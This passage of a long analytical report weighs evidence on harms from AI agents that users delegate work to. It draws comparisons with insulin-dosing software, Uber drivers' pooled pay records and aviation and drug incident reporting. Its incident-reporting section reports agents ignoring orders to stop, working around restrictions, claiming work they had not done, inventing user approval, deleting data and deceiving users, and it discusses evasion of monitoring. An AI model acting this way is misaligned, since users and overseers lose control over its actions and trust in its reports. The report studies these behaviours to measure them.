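The number also came from a sensor, whereas Ruth relies on her agent's own summary. But sensors can be wrong. One self-tracker studied by Choe and colleagues compared two glucose meters and found that one's readings explained only 46% of the variation in the other's. A faulty sensor would be especially misleading here, because the software would choose the wrong dose and the record would still look fine. The Loop researchers therefore also had participants mail in blood samples for a lab test that reflects average blood sugar over the previous few months. Those results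 improved too, from 6.8% to 6.5%.

Doctors also knew which glucose readings were dangerous, so researchers could detect risk before serious harm occurred. In the Loop study, the typical participant spent at least 15 minutes below 54 mg/dL about 0.7 times a week, or roughly 18 times in six months. Severe hypoglycemia occurred once for every 11 participants. Because the warning sign was about 200 times as common as the harm, a few hundred people were enough to show whether the software was raising or lowering users' risk. Few of the harms that worry Ruth have a warning sign like this. For example, her agent can handle a client's contract perfectly for 11 months and then send it to the wrong person.

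Loop stored its data on the user's phone, so participants could send it to researchers without asking a pump manufacturer. Wolf and De Groot list data that users can't access as one of the main barriers to personal science, and many delegators face it too. Developers can often export their coding agents' sessions, but users of consumer agents may get little more than a list of completed tasks.

The code was also open, so anyone who saw a strange dose could trace the calculation that produced it. Open code helps less with an AI agent, because reading the program around the language model won't explain why the model took "tidy up my inbox" to include a client's unanswered complaint.

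The CREATE trial could recruit a control group because most participants had never used an automated insulin system, and those in the control group received one after six months. METR's programmers, by contrast, already relied on AI and didn't want to work without it. A trial of agents is therefore easiest to run before most people depend on them, and for coding that time has probably passed.

Loop has two other advantages over AI agents. When it loses its connection, the pump returns to its ordinary schedule, which is the treatment the patient would have had without Loop. An agent that stops halfway through canceling one flight and booking another may leave its user with neither. The second advantage is that blood sugar doesn't change in order to fool the software. A swindler who learns that software pays Ruth's invoices can change his forgeries until one works, so last year's record may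 be a poor guide to next year's risk.

### Agent jobs that resemble insulin dosing

The comparison works for some narrow jobs, and gets worse as the results become harder to measure.

| Job | What users could measure | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling a home's heating | Room temperature, energy use | Hardly anywhere, if a separate thermometer keeps the record |
| Adding and removing web servers as demand changes | Response times, failed requests, cost | Rare outages that affect every site at once |
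| Paying regular bills | Late payments, wrong amounts, new payees | Forgeries, which give little warning and change over time |
| Writing code that has automatic tests | Tests passed, changes later reversed | Security flaws that the tests don't cover |
| Answering clients' email | Response time, complaints | Almost everywhere, because harm may appear months later or affect somebody else |

A few hundred users could probably study heating and servers the way the Loop community studied insulin delivery. They would agree on one outcome to measure and the level at which it becomes dangerous, share their logs, and follow everyone who starts, including those who quit. Randomizing would be easy, since few people would mind if their thermostat ran on its old schedule every other week.

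Bill payments could be monitored in a partly similar way to glucose. Ruth's bank keeps a record that her agent can't edit, and payments to unfamiliar accounts could serve as a warning sign, though a much cruder one than a low glucose reading. If a thousand people like her pooled those records, they could learn how often agents pay late or pay the wrong amount. They would learn much less about forged invoices, and nothing about what their agents were writing to clients.

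## Gig workers managed by algorithms

Uber drivers have already pooled their records, as a thousand people like Ruth could. Many suspected that the company was keeping more of each fare than it admitted, and no driver could check this alone.

These drivers work under algorithmic management, in which software assigns work, sets pay, rates people and suspends them. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026), a study of gig work in India, lists its usual features as continuous monitoring and assessment, decisions that take effect automatically, contact with a system instead of a person, and little openness about how it works. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) report in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that about 43 million people in the European Union work through apps.

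Gig workers have lived for more than a decade with software that has standing authority, though they are not heavy delegators. Researchers have studied them with interviews, surveys, company data and at least one large randomized trial.

### What drivers first noticed

The term "algorithmic management" goes back to *Working with Machines* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2015), a study of Uber and Lyft drivers. The drivers used online forums to work out together how the software chose jobs for them. *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* (Rosenblat and Stark, 2016) reported on nine months of research with Uber drivers. Uber described the drivers as free and flexible entrepreneurs but had a lot of indirect control over how they worked. Much of that control depended on the company knowing things that drivers didn't.

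Interviews and forums are good for finding suspicions like this but not for testing them. One British driver said that when no jobs arrive, he wonders whether the system is ignoring him because he has just rejected two, and decides to accept the next one "whether it suits me or not". Indian workers believe that orders slow down just as they approach a bonus. These accounts show that people change their behavior because of what they think the software does. Checking whether their suspicions are right would require the dispatch records of many workers.

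Gig workers' fears of being penalized by an algorithm are sometimes justified. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system had unlawfully cut workers' access to shifts after they missed work, even when they had been ill or on strike. In other cases, the rule workers fear may hardly exist. Centre for WHS's *Road safety messaging trial with food delivery workers in the gig economy* (2021), an Australian government report, found that many couriers expected a penalty for missing the delivery time in the app. Most of the major platforms said they penalized lateness only when it was significant and repeated. The platforms had an obvious reason to say so, but if it was true, couriers were rushing to follow a rule they had largely imagined.

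### 1.5 million trips

For years Uber took a fixed share of each fare in Britain, first 20% and then 25%. It introduced dynamic pricing in London in early 2023 and in the rest of the country by the summer. The passenger's price and the driver's pay now vary separately from trip to trip. The app stopped showing drivers what the passenger had paid, and Uber barred them from asking.

Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) got around this in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* by using data protection law, which lets people demand a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Through Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit that represents gig workers, 258 drivers obtained their records and volunteered them for the study. A typical response contained more than 40 files, and no trip number linked a fare to a payment, so the researchers matched the two by time. The resulting dataset covers over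 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024, although for about a year before dynamic pricing the files no longer showed what passengers had paid.

| | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's pay per hour, including time waiting for jobs | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Driver's pay per hour, pickups and trips only | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's share of the fare, mean | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's share of the fare, median | 25% | 29% |
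| Left for Uber per hour of driving, after paying the driver | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay figures compare the year before with the year after, adjusted for inflation, and don't account for fuel, insurance or repairs. There are two rows because a British employment tribunal counts waiting as work and Uber doesn't. Waiting time has also grown, and in most months since 2023 drivers have spent more time waiting for a job than carrying passengers.

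The last row shows a 38% rise between two periods, 2020 to early 2022 and March 2023 to October 2024. If the figures are not adjusted for inflation, the real increase would be closer to 15%, because consumer prices rose by roughly a fifth over that time.

An Uber spokesman had already responded to press reports that the company sometimes took nearly half of a fare, saying such shares were "not the case when averaged out over the week" and that its overall share had been stable for years. The mean in the table supports his claim, but Uber can take more money without changing its average share. Suppose a driver has two trips, with fares of £10 and £40. At a fixed 25%, Uber keeps £12.50 and the driver gets £37.50. If Uber instead takes 10% of the small fare and 40% of the large one, the average of the two percentages is still 25%, but Uber keeps £17 and the driver gets £33. In the real trips,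 Binns and colleagues found that Uber's share tended to rise with the fare.

### What no single driver could see

One driver asked a passenger what she had paid for a trip that earned him £32. She had paid £64, which proves that Uber sometimes takes half. Even if he had asked passengers all year, he could not have learned whether his trips were typical of other drivers' or whether Uber's larger shares of his expensive fares were a coincidence.

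A single driver also can't easily interpret a change in pay, because a bad year may be bad luck. The study had records from 114 drivers for the full year before and the full year after the change to dynamic pricing. Hourly pay fell for 93 of them and rose for 21. If each driver had been equally likely to gain or lose, a split that uneven would almost never happen. Any of the 21 whose pay rose could have written an honest, favorable account of dynamic pricing.

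The pooled records are much weaker evidence about cause. All 114 drivers worked in the same market, so a fall in demand or an influx of new drivers would have hurt most of them at once. Binns and colleagues say their design can't isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay, though the variation in Uber's share follows directly from dynamic pricing.

The drivers were also volunteers, drawn from roughly 100,000 in Britain, who had signed up with an organization that campaigns against Uber's practices. Their ages and sexes were similar to those of drivers in general, but their pay may not have been. The study used records requested after dynamic pricing began, when drivers whose pay had just fallen had the most reason to join. The 93 to 21 split may therefore overstate the proportion of drivers who lost out. Volunteering is less likely to explain why Uber took a larger share of higher fares.

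The researchers also trained a statistical model on each year's trips and used it to predict pay in later years. They scored it with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model no better than guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. Trips from 2021 predicted 2022 pay well (0.84), but trips from 2022 predicted 2023 pay very badly (−54). Binns and colleagues conclude that what drivers had learned about good times and places became much less useful. But models trained on trips from 2016 and 2017 predicted 2023 pay fairly well (0.68 and 0.79), which is odd if dynamic pricing had overturned the old patterns. Uber's records changed in 2022, so the −54 score may partly reflect that change.

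American drivers have pooled records too. In *FairFare* (2025), 45 drivers contributed data on 76,625 rides. Passengers paid $24.71 on average, of which drivers received $13.60 in base pay, plus $2.82 in tips. The project influenced a Colorado law that requires platforms to show drivers the fare, distance and direction before they accept a ride. Kala (2025) assembled records of about 2 million trips by 647 drivers to study Uber's 2022 switch from fixed rates to pay set by an algorithm.

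### Crashes, injuries and fatigue

Evidence on physical safety is thinner than evidence on pay, because every trip involves a payment and very few involve a crash. It is also hard to separate the risks of algorithmic management from the risks of the job, since delivering food by motorcycle in evening traffic is dangerous whoever gives the orders. *Online on-demand delivery services of food and alcohol*, a research review, cites a study in which the arrival of delivery platforms in 18 Chinese cities was associated with 611 more road incidents and 51 more deaths per city each year. Incidents and deaths would probably also have risen if the same number of riders had taken their orders from a human dispatcher.

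Christie and Ward (2023), in *Delivering hot food on motorcycles*, surveyed 319 riders in Britain. Some were gig riders who found work through apps, and others were employed directly by restaurants or food chains. According to ETSC's *Road collisions more likely for takeaway riders in the gig economy* (2022), 25% of the gig riders and 7% of the employed riders reported a collision that damaged their vehicle. Gig riders were also more likely to say that time pressure led them to speed (56% compared with 39%) and that their phone distracted them (57% compared with 21%).

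Among gig riders, 11% reported an injury to themselves or someone else, compared with 6% of employees. Even if the survey had equal numbers of each, the 95% interval for that difference would run from about −1 to 11 percentage points, so it could be chance. The gap in damage is too large to be chance. But these figures are shares of riders and don't account for hours worked, and gig riders may spend more hours on the road. Pay could also contribute to the gap, since gig riders, unlike employees, are usually paid per delivery, and a restaurant could pay its own staff that way without any software.

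Roadside observation gave a different result. QUT (2022), an Australian university, reports that researchers in Brisbane watched 2,274 delivery cyclists and 1,127 private ones. Of all the riders who met a red light, 24% didn't stop, and whether they were delivering food made little direct difference. This comparison doesn't rely on riders' own accounts, but it is limited to bicycles and doesn't cover speed or crashes.

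Two studies come closer to isolating the software's effect by comparing different rules for the same job. Hsu, Lee and Io Wong (2024) measured how couriers accelerated and wove through traffic. Foodpanda paid bonuses during particular hours, and its riders took more risks in those hours. Uber Eats riders, whose bonuses were cumulative, took risks consistently. The bonus rule therefore probably has some effect on how people ride. Bonus hours are presumably busy, but if traffic alone explained the difference, Uber Eats riders would probably also have taken more risks at those times.

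The other study found that an optional AI system for assigning orders made work safer for riders at Baedal Minjok, South Korea's largest food-delivery platform. Karamshetty, Kyung and colleagues compared the change in accident rates among riders who adopted the system with the change among other riders over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences. Adoption cut the accident rate by 60%, and less experienced riders benefited most. This is probably the best evidence on crashes, because the job stayed the same while the software changed. The method assumes that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, which could be false if riders adopted the system when they had decided to be more careful.

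Riders who had an accident while using the system became less likely to use it, unless they already had a lot of experience with it. The earlier example of 10,000 starters assumed that harmed people quit more often, and this is a real case of that pattern.

The Australian report describes a randomized trial that a delivery platform ran in Sydney and Melbourne in April and May 2021. The platform sent 7,066 couriers four weekly messages explaining, among other things, that delivery times were estimates. Another 7,215 couriers got no messages. The messages had no detectable effect on average speed over 1.6 million deliveries, and 67% of the couriers who were sent them never opened any.

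The full results suggest that the messages did not have even the modest effect the report infers. Couriers who opened at least one message traveled 3% slower than the control group, but couriers who read safety messages were probably slower to begin with. If the messages had slowed a third of the couriers by 3%, and these made about a third of the deliveries, the whole group should have been about 1% slower. That is outside the trial's 95% interval, which runs from about 0.5% slower to 1.1% faster. A trial of this size could have tested a change in the algorithm itself, such as longer delivery times, which would have been far more informative than testing a message about it.

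There is little good evidence on fatigue. Australian couriers admit to working tired, and some Indian platforms log drivers off after a set number of hours, but neither fact shows how many crashes tiredness causes or forced breaks prevent. Company figures may also miss crashes. In a Georgetown University study of about 40 delivery workers in Washington, described by ZNetwork, 23% had been in a collision on the job, and several said they did not tell the company about crashes because they feared losing work.

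### Gig workers and delegators compared

The most important difference between Ruth and an Uber driver is that she gives orders to her software, while the driver takes orders from Uber's software.

| | Gig worker | Heavy delegator |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds authority | The company, through its software | The user, who lends it to the agent |
| Cost of leaving | The income | Convenience, and perhaps some lost skill |
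| Who sets the goal | The company | The user, through a product the company designed |
| Who holds the logs | The company | Usually the company; the user, for some coding agents |
| Who bears the harm | Mostly the worker, and other road users | The user, and third parties such as clients |

A driver's low pay doesn't show that delegation failed, because the software may be doing what Uber wants. Records of gig work therefore can't be used to estimate how often Ruth's agent will act against her instructions. They are better evidence of what happens when a company runs the software, holds the records and has its own interests. Ruth sets her agent's goals, but if she asks for "a good hotel near the station", the company's product determines what counts as good.

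Ruth and a gig driver would face different problems if they left. Ruth can withdraw her agent's access at any time, but she may have forgotten how to do her accounts herself. A driver who logs off earns nothing, and the company can also remove him. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a survey of platform workers in Texas in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those workers were later cleared of wrongdoing. Drivers in a dozen countries told Human Rights Watch that they accepted unsafe rides because a refusal could lower their rating and put their account at risk.

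*Zero for 27* (Thoughts of European, 2026) quotes a delivery rider in Cyprus who expected to bear the cost of an accident himself: "The company will not pay anything for me." Ruth, however, can pass some of her losses on to people who never chose the arrangement. If her agent starts hiring proofreaders, rating their work and dropping the slow ones, those proofreaders will be in much the same position as the rider.

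### Need and enthusiasm

Gig workers and delegators also start for different reasons. Allouard, Cecere and colleagues (2026) studied the gradual spread of Uber Eats and Deliveroo across France and found that when the platforms reached an area, registrations of delivery workers rose sharply, mostly among men and especially migrant men. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a survey of about 1,000 workers in Paris and Bordeaux, who earned less than €4 an hour after expenses. Heavy delegators, by contrast, tend to be enthusiasts with some money and technical skill.

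People who need the income will often stay after being harmed, while people who joined out of curiosity can leave. In the example of 10,000 starters, only 20% of the harmed delegators stayed, so a true harm rate of 10% appeared to be only 2.7%. If 70% of them had stayed, as gig workers who need the money might, the rate would have appeared to be 8.9%. The Korean riders behaved more like delegators, probably because they could stop using the dispatch system and keep their job.

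But gig workers have stronger reasons to hide harm. A rider who fears deactivation may not tell the platform about a crash, whereas Ruth loses nothing by complaining to her AI company if she notices the problem. The worst-injured riders may also be unable to keep working, even if they badly need the money, so surveys of current gig workers will miss some of the most serious cases. They probably still understate harm less than surveys of current delegators do.

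### Who can get the records

Binns and colleagues relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that Britain kept after Brexit. Article 15 gives people a right to a copy of their personal data, and Article 20 gives them a right to some of it in machine-readable form. Worker Info Exchange often had to complain to regulators or use lawyers before platforms would respond properly to requests.

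Drivers also went to court in the Netherlands, where Uber has its European headquarters. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled largely in favor of drivers who had sought data from Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company. It ordered the companies to disclose more about automated decisions that significantly affected drivers. It also rejected the argument that drivers had abused their right to request data by organizing their requests together. Had the court accepted that argument, pooled studies would be much harder to run in Europe.

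In August 2026 the Dutch privacy regulator fined Uber €825 million for deactivating drivers through automated systems without properly informing them or providing adequate human review, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered conduct between 2018 and 2022. Uber said it would appeal. Enforcement this slow may still help drivers, but an AI agent from 2022 would be out of use long before a regulator ruled on it.

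The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, goes further than the GDPR. Platforms must tell workers about the automated systems that monitor and make decisions about them. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) explains that only a person may decide to suspend or dismiss a worker, and that workers can contest significant decisions and ask for a human to review them. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law.

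Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia were the only four of the 27 EU countries to meet the deadline (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had implemented parts of the directive, and about ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft.

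This directive doesn't cover Ruth, because she is her AI company's customer, not its worker. If she lived in London or Lisbon, she could still use the general right in Article 15 to request the personal data in her agent's logs. Researchers have used such requests to study Apple's voice assistant, Siri. The United States has no general federal right like this, though some states, including California, let consumers request their personal information. Laws that require developers to report AI incidents to the government don't give users their logs.

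A copy of the log would also be less useful to Ruth than Uber's files were to drivers. The drivers were worried about low pay, and the files recorded their pay directly. Ruth's log wouldn't show which payments went to forgers. Courts have yet to settle whether a company must also hand over the model's intermediate reasoning, which might explain why the agent paid.

Pooled logs would be most useful for finding small, regular biases like the ones in Uber's pricing. Suppose an agent favors hotels that pay its maker a commission, and users pay an average of $6 more per booking than they would for equally good rooms. Ruth makes 20 bookings a year, and the difference between what she pays and the best comparable price has a standard deviation of $60. Her average would be uncertain by about plus or minus $26, so she could not detect the $6 from a year of her own bookings. Pooling the logs of 258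 users like her would reduce the uncertainty to about $1.60, which is small enough to make the bias obvious.

Someone would have to collect those logs safely. For the Uber study, a computer in Worker Info Exchange's office first cleaned the files, and the researchers received them without names or email addresses. Removing Ruth's name from her agent's log would not be enough, because the log also contains her clients' contracts. She could share a list of dates, prices and sellers with much less risk, so it is more practical to pool data on what agents buy than on what they write.

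## Incident reporting

Pooled logs can reveal a small bias that affects every hotel booking, but outsiders usually learn of a one-off event, such as a wiped folder or an insulting email, only if somebody reports it. Several organizations now collect reports of AI agents misbehaving, and California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require developers to report the worst cases. Like single accounts, these reports can show that a kind of harm happens, but not how often.

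### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs the Loss of Control Observatory, which searches X for posts in which people show an AI system misbehaving. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the prototype, which searched for scheming, defined as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and for behavior that resembles scheming or might lead to it. An agent that openly disregards an instruction therefore counts.

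Between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026, the researchers collected 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI and contained a word suggesting misbehavior or alarm. Each post also had to include a picture or a link to a shared chat, because the researchers wanted to see transcripts and not just stories about them. They then had a cheap language model filter the posts, with instructions to keep any doubtful ones. It discarded 94.6%, leaving 183,420.

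A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read these posts and their screenshots and scored the evidence in each from 0 to 9. A score of 5 requires clear evidence of what looks more like misaligned or covert behavior than an ordinary mistake. Fewer than one in 200 posts, 895 in total, scored 5 or more. Merging posts about the same event left 698 distinct incidents.

In these incidents, agents ignored orders to stop, worked around restrictions, claimed to have done things they hadn't, and occasionally invented their user's approval. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found nothing catastrophic, and most of the harm was minor or easy to repair. In the more harmful cases, it was hard to tell scheming from incompetence. For example, an agent that deletes a database may have misunderstood what its user wanted.

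The total of 698 incidents depends heavily on the cutoff score of 5. A cutoff of 6 would have left only 182, because 516 incidents scored exactly 5.

The count of 895 also depends on the model making very few mistakes. On a test set of 52 posts, the model's scores agreed with the human consensus (0.77) about as well as two human experts agreed with each other (0.70), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This supports the model's scores on similar posts, but almost all of the 183,420 posts contained no credible incident, so even a tiny error rate would matter. If the model wrongly gave a 5 to 0.2% of them, it would add about 365 false reports, or 41% of the 895. A test of 52 posts is far too small to detect an error rate that low.

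The search also misses many incidents. It covers one platform, whose users lean toward technology professionals, and it skips posts without a picture or a chat link. Many professionals can't publish their transcripts because they contain employers' or clients' secrets. Above all, people can only report incidents they notice, and heavy delegators like Ruth rarely watch what their agents do.

### Why did the count rise?

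The Observatory found 65 incidents in the first month of the study and 319 in the last, an increase of 4.9 times. The daily counts rule out chance as the explanation, but agents getting worse, people using them more and people posting more would all raise the count. The number found is roughly a product of four things:

incidents found = agent tasks × failures per task × share of failures that users post × share of those posts that the search accepts

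Shaffer Shane and colleagues tested whether increased posting explained the rise in credible incidents by comparing it with the growth in two broader groups of posts. Posts that passed the first screening, which they treat as general discussion of scheming, increased 1.7-fold, and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction increased 1.3-fold. Credible incidents grew much faster than either group.

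This is good evidence against the simplest version of the posting explanation, that people just complained more about AI. It is weaker evidence against other versions. For example, people may complain about AI as often as before but have learned that a screenshot of an agent's commands gets attention. Summer Yue's February posts about her inbox fell within the final month and may have prompted other people to share similar stories.

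Increased use of agents could explain much of the rest. If people gave agents three times as many tasks in March as in October, and the share of failures they posted rose by 60%, the count would be 4.8 times as high even if agents failed at the same rate. Tripling is plausible because OpenClaw came out in November 2025, a month into the study, and use of OpenAI's Codex grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026.

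The move from chatbots to agents could also explain why credible incidents rose from 0.21% to 0.61% of the posts that passed screening. An agent that misbehaves leaves a list of commands and a missing folder, which are less open to interpretation than a strange paragraph from a chatbot. As more people use agents, more of their complaints will include convincing evidence.

Later figures make it look less likely that steadily worsening agents are the main cause. The Observatory recorded 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). July's count was slightly below the 319 recorded in the 32 days to 12 March, and June's was about half that number. In the 30 days to 7 August, the Observatory recorded 338 incidents, or 11.3 a day, above the previous peak of 10.5 a day in March. News reports emphasized this record and the near doubling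 from June to July.

The count therefore rose, halved in the spring and doubled again in July, all within a year. Particular products and bursts of publicity probably explain these swings better than changes in how safe agents were. GPT-5.6 launched in July, and a post about its file deletions went viral that month, so the popular launch, the publicity and a model more prone to overwriting data may all have contributed to the increase.

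The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) also reports that a growing proportion of incidents involve more severe deception. More use alone wouldn't change that proportion, so this is some evidence that agents' behavior is changing. It could also mean that people no longer post the milder cases.

The Observatory's figures support the claim that total incidents have grown since the autumn of 2025, which matters to anyone planning for the consequences. Ruth wants to know whether a given task is now more likely to go wrong, and the figures are only weak evidence that it is. Answering her question would require dividing the number of incidents involving one model by the number of sessions people ran with it. Only the companies have the session count, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they can't supply it.

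### What other collections contain

The incident with Summer Yue's inbox is useful for comparing collections because it was a well-known case of an agent defying its user. The Observatory's paper lists an incident that matches it. The AI Incident Database, whose editors work largely from news reports, also includes it, as entry 1542. Entry 1526 concerns an event on 4 June, so if the editors number entries in order, they added Yue's at least three months after it happened.

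Such delays make the database's totals a misleading measure of trends. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports that the database gained 148 entries between May and July 2026. It had gained 109 in the previous three months, many of them about older events. The rise doesn't show that AI did more harm in the summer. For example, Atherton noticed reports of faked videos around Kosovo's election, then found earlier ones by searching back through the local press. He warns readers not to treat the resulting cluster as a measure of frequency.

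Only 11 of the 148 entries are in the group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, and several of those concern criminals using AI to attack other people. The Observatory recorded 464 incidents in June and July alone. The two organizations count different things, but Shaffer Shane and colleagues also checked the database for their own incidents and found only a small fraction of them. Journalists usually don't cover incidents like an agent wiping a stranger's test server. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes an effort to sort the database's reports into consistent categories with language models. That makes the entries easier to analyze but doesn't add the incidents that never reached the news.

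The OECD's monitor also gathers incidents from the news, and its count depends heavily on what is treated as one incident. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is a single entry covering the whole July surge of more than 300 events. Its AI-written explanation refers to injury from cyberattacks, although the Observatory had said that most of the events caused no significant harm. The monitor held about 18,700 incidents and hazards in the autumn of 2026. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but the amount of AI news reflects journalists' interest in AI, not how much people use it.

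METR's catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, is much smaller and more carefully chosen, with 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. METR grades each case for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception. Twenty-five cases involved both. In five cases, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look, but no agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the logs.

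That last finding is encouraging because it means routine monitoring could have caught every case. It is also to be expected, because the catalogue consists of incidents that somebody caught, and an agent that had successfully erased its logs would be less likely to appear in it.

None of the 44 incidents came directly from a user's own post, so the catalogue omits the one involving Yue's inbox. Eighteen came from METR's tests, where its staff picked the most interesting examples from more than 100 cheating solutions. Two came anonymously from companies. The other 24 came from documents that developers had published, 21 from Anthropic's safety documents and three from an OpenAI blog post. Nearly half of the catalogue concerns Anthropic's models, mainly because Anthropic described its incidents in enough detail to include. A company that published nothing would appear to have had no incidents.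 METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose.

There are probably many more incidents than any of these collections contain. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behavior by their models. Even if 99% turned out to be trivial, the remaining few hundred would far outnumber METR's 44.

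### Aviation: confess and keep your license

Airlines once faced a similar problem. In December 1974, a TWA flight approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told United, which warned its pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

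In 1976, the Aviation Safety Reporting System began collecting reports of such near misses from everyone. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for it, but NASA runs it, so pilots don't have to report their mistakes to the agency that can take away their license. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude, for example, can send NASA a report. Analysts read it, call the pilot if they need more detail, and then remove anything that could identify the people involved. They stamp the date on the part of the form with the pilot's name, return it to the pilot, and keep no copy.

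That stamped slip protects the pilot from a fine or a suspended license if the FAA later finds out about the mistake by other means, though the FAA can still record a violation. To qualify, the pilot must have filed within ten days, and the mistake must have been inadvertent. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years.

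People do admit mistakes under this arrangement. In a set of reports NASA has published, a tower controller describes clearing an aircraft onto a runway while another was about to land on it. Another controller admits to not correcting a pilot who had read back the wrong radio frequency. NASA's report numbers have passed two million. NASA uses the reports to alert airports and airlines to specific hazards, such as a confusing chart, and researchers search them for patterns.

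NASA warns against using the reports to estimate how common a problem is. The number of flights is well known, but nobody knows what share of mistakes pilots report, so dividing reports by flights gives the wrong rate. Immunity also affects the share of mistakes reported, because a pilot who thinks a controller saw the mistake has a stronger reason to file than one who believes nobody noticed.

A similar system for AI agents could collect cases that people won't post on X. It would need a host that neither sells agents nor punishes their users. Confidentiality would probably help Ruth more than immunity, because if her agent leaks a contract, she has more to fear from losing the client than from any regulator. Companies might need both. METR promised anonymity to the companies in its assessment, and they contributed two of the assessment's 44 incidents.

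### Medicine: a suspicion, then a study

Doctors and patients also report suspected side effects voluntarily. Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme in 1964, after the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their method to it because, in both, individual reports may be wrong but the collection can still be useful.

Spontaneous reports work best as a first warning of harms too rare to show up in trials. In 1999 the US vaccine reporting system had received 15 reports of infants with a blocked bowel after a new rotavirus vaccine. The reports couldn't prove that the vaccine was responsible, since some infants develop the condition anyway, but they prompted health officials to suspend its use and run studies comparing affected infants with healthy ones. The studies found roughly one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants,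 and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine.

The reports don't give a rate, mainly because most people never file a report. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had compared reports of side effects with a more thorough search for them. In the median study, 94% of reactions had gone unreported.

About six in 100 reactions were reported, but multiplying the number of reports by 17 would not reliably correct for this because under-reporting ranged from 82% to 98% across the middle half of the studies. At those rates, 100 reports could represent anything from about 560 to 5,000 reactions. Researchers also can't assume that serious harms get reported, since the median under-reporting was still 95% in the hospital studies that looked at serious reactions separately.

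No one has done this calculation for AI agents, so the medical figure can't be used to estimate how many incidents the Observatory misses. The method would transfer well, though. With users' consent, researchers could search a random sample of their logs for deleted files, then check how many of the affected users had told anyone.

Drug regulators can also use reports without knowing how many people take a drug, by checking whether one kind of reaction makes up an unusually large share of that drug's reports. Suppose 40 of 200 reports about one AI agent involve deleted files, compared with 50 of 1,000 reports about other agents. Deleted files then account for 20% of the first agent's reports and 5% of the others'.

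reporting odds ratio = (40 ÷ 160) ÷ (50 ÷ 950) ≈ 4.8

If the first agent simply has more users, or users who complain more about everything, the 40 and the 160 grow together and the ratio stays the same. A ratio of 4.8 is therefore a reason to investigate how that agent deletes files. It doesn't mean that the agent deletes files 4.8 times as often, because an agent that rarely fails in other ways would also have a high ratio. Publicity can also distort the ratio, a problem regulators also face when a drug is in the news. After a viral post about one agent deleting files, its users become more likely to report deletions in particular.

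### What developers must report by law

A legal duty to report incidents could reduce under-reporting, at least for the incidents the law covers. But existing AI laws cover very few of the things that go wrong for heavy delegators.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It requires developers of the most powerful models to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or to alert the authorities within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public can report such incidents too. The law's definition has four parts:

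- Someone gains access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

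A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. One wiped home directory is far below that threshold, and one wrongly sent email doesn't meet it either. Even if a faulty update wiped 100,000 directories at once and each loss was worth $10,000, the total would only just reach $1 billion.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report incidents. Legislators amended it to follow California's law closely, so the main difference relevant here is the shorter reporting deadline. The act doesn't cover Ruth's problems either.

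The EU's AI Act is broader. It defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must report these incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. An assistant that answers email isn't normally high-risk. But providers of the most capable general-purpose models must separately report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, and that requirement could cover the model behind Ruth's agent.

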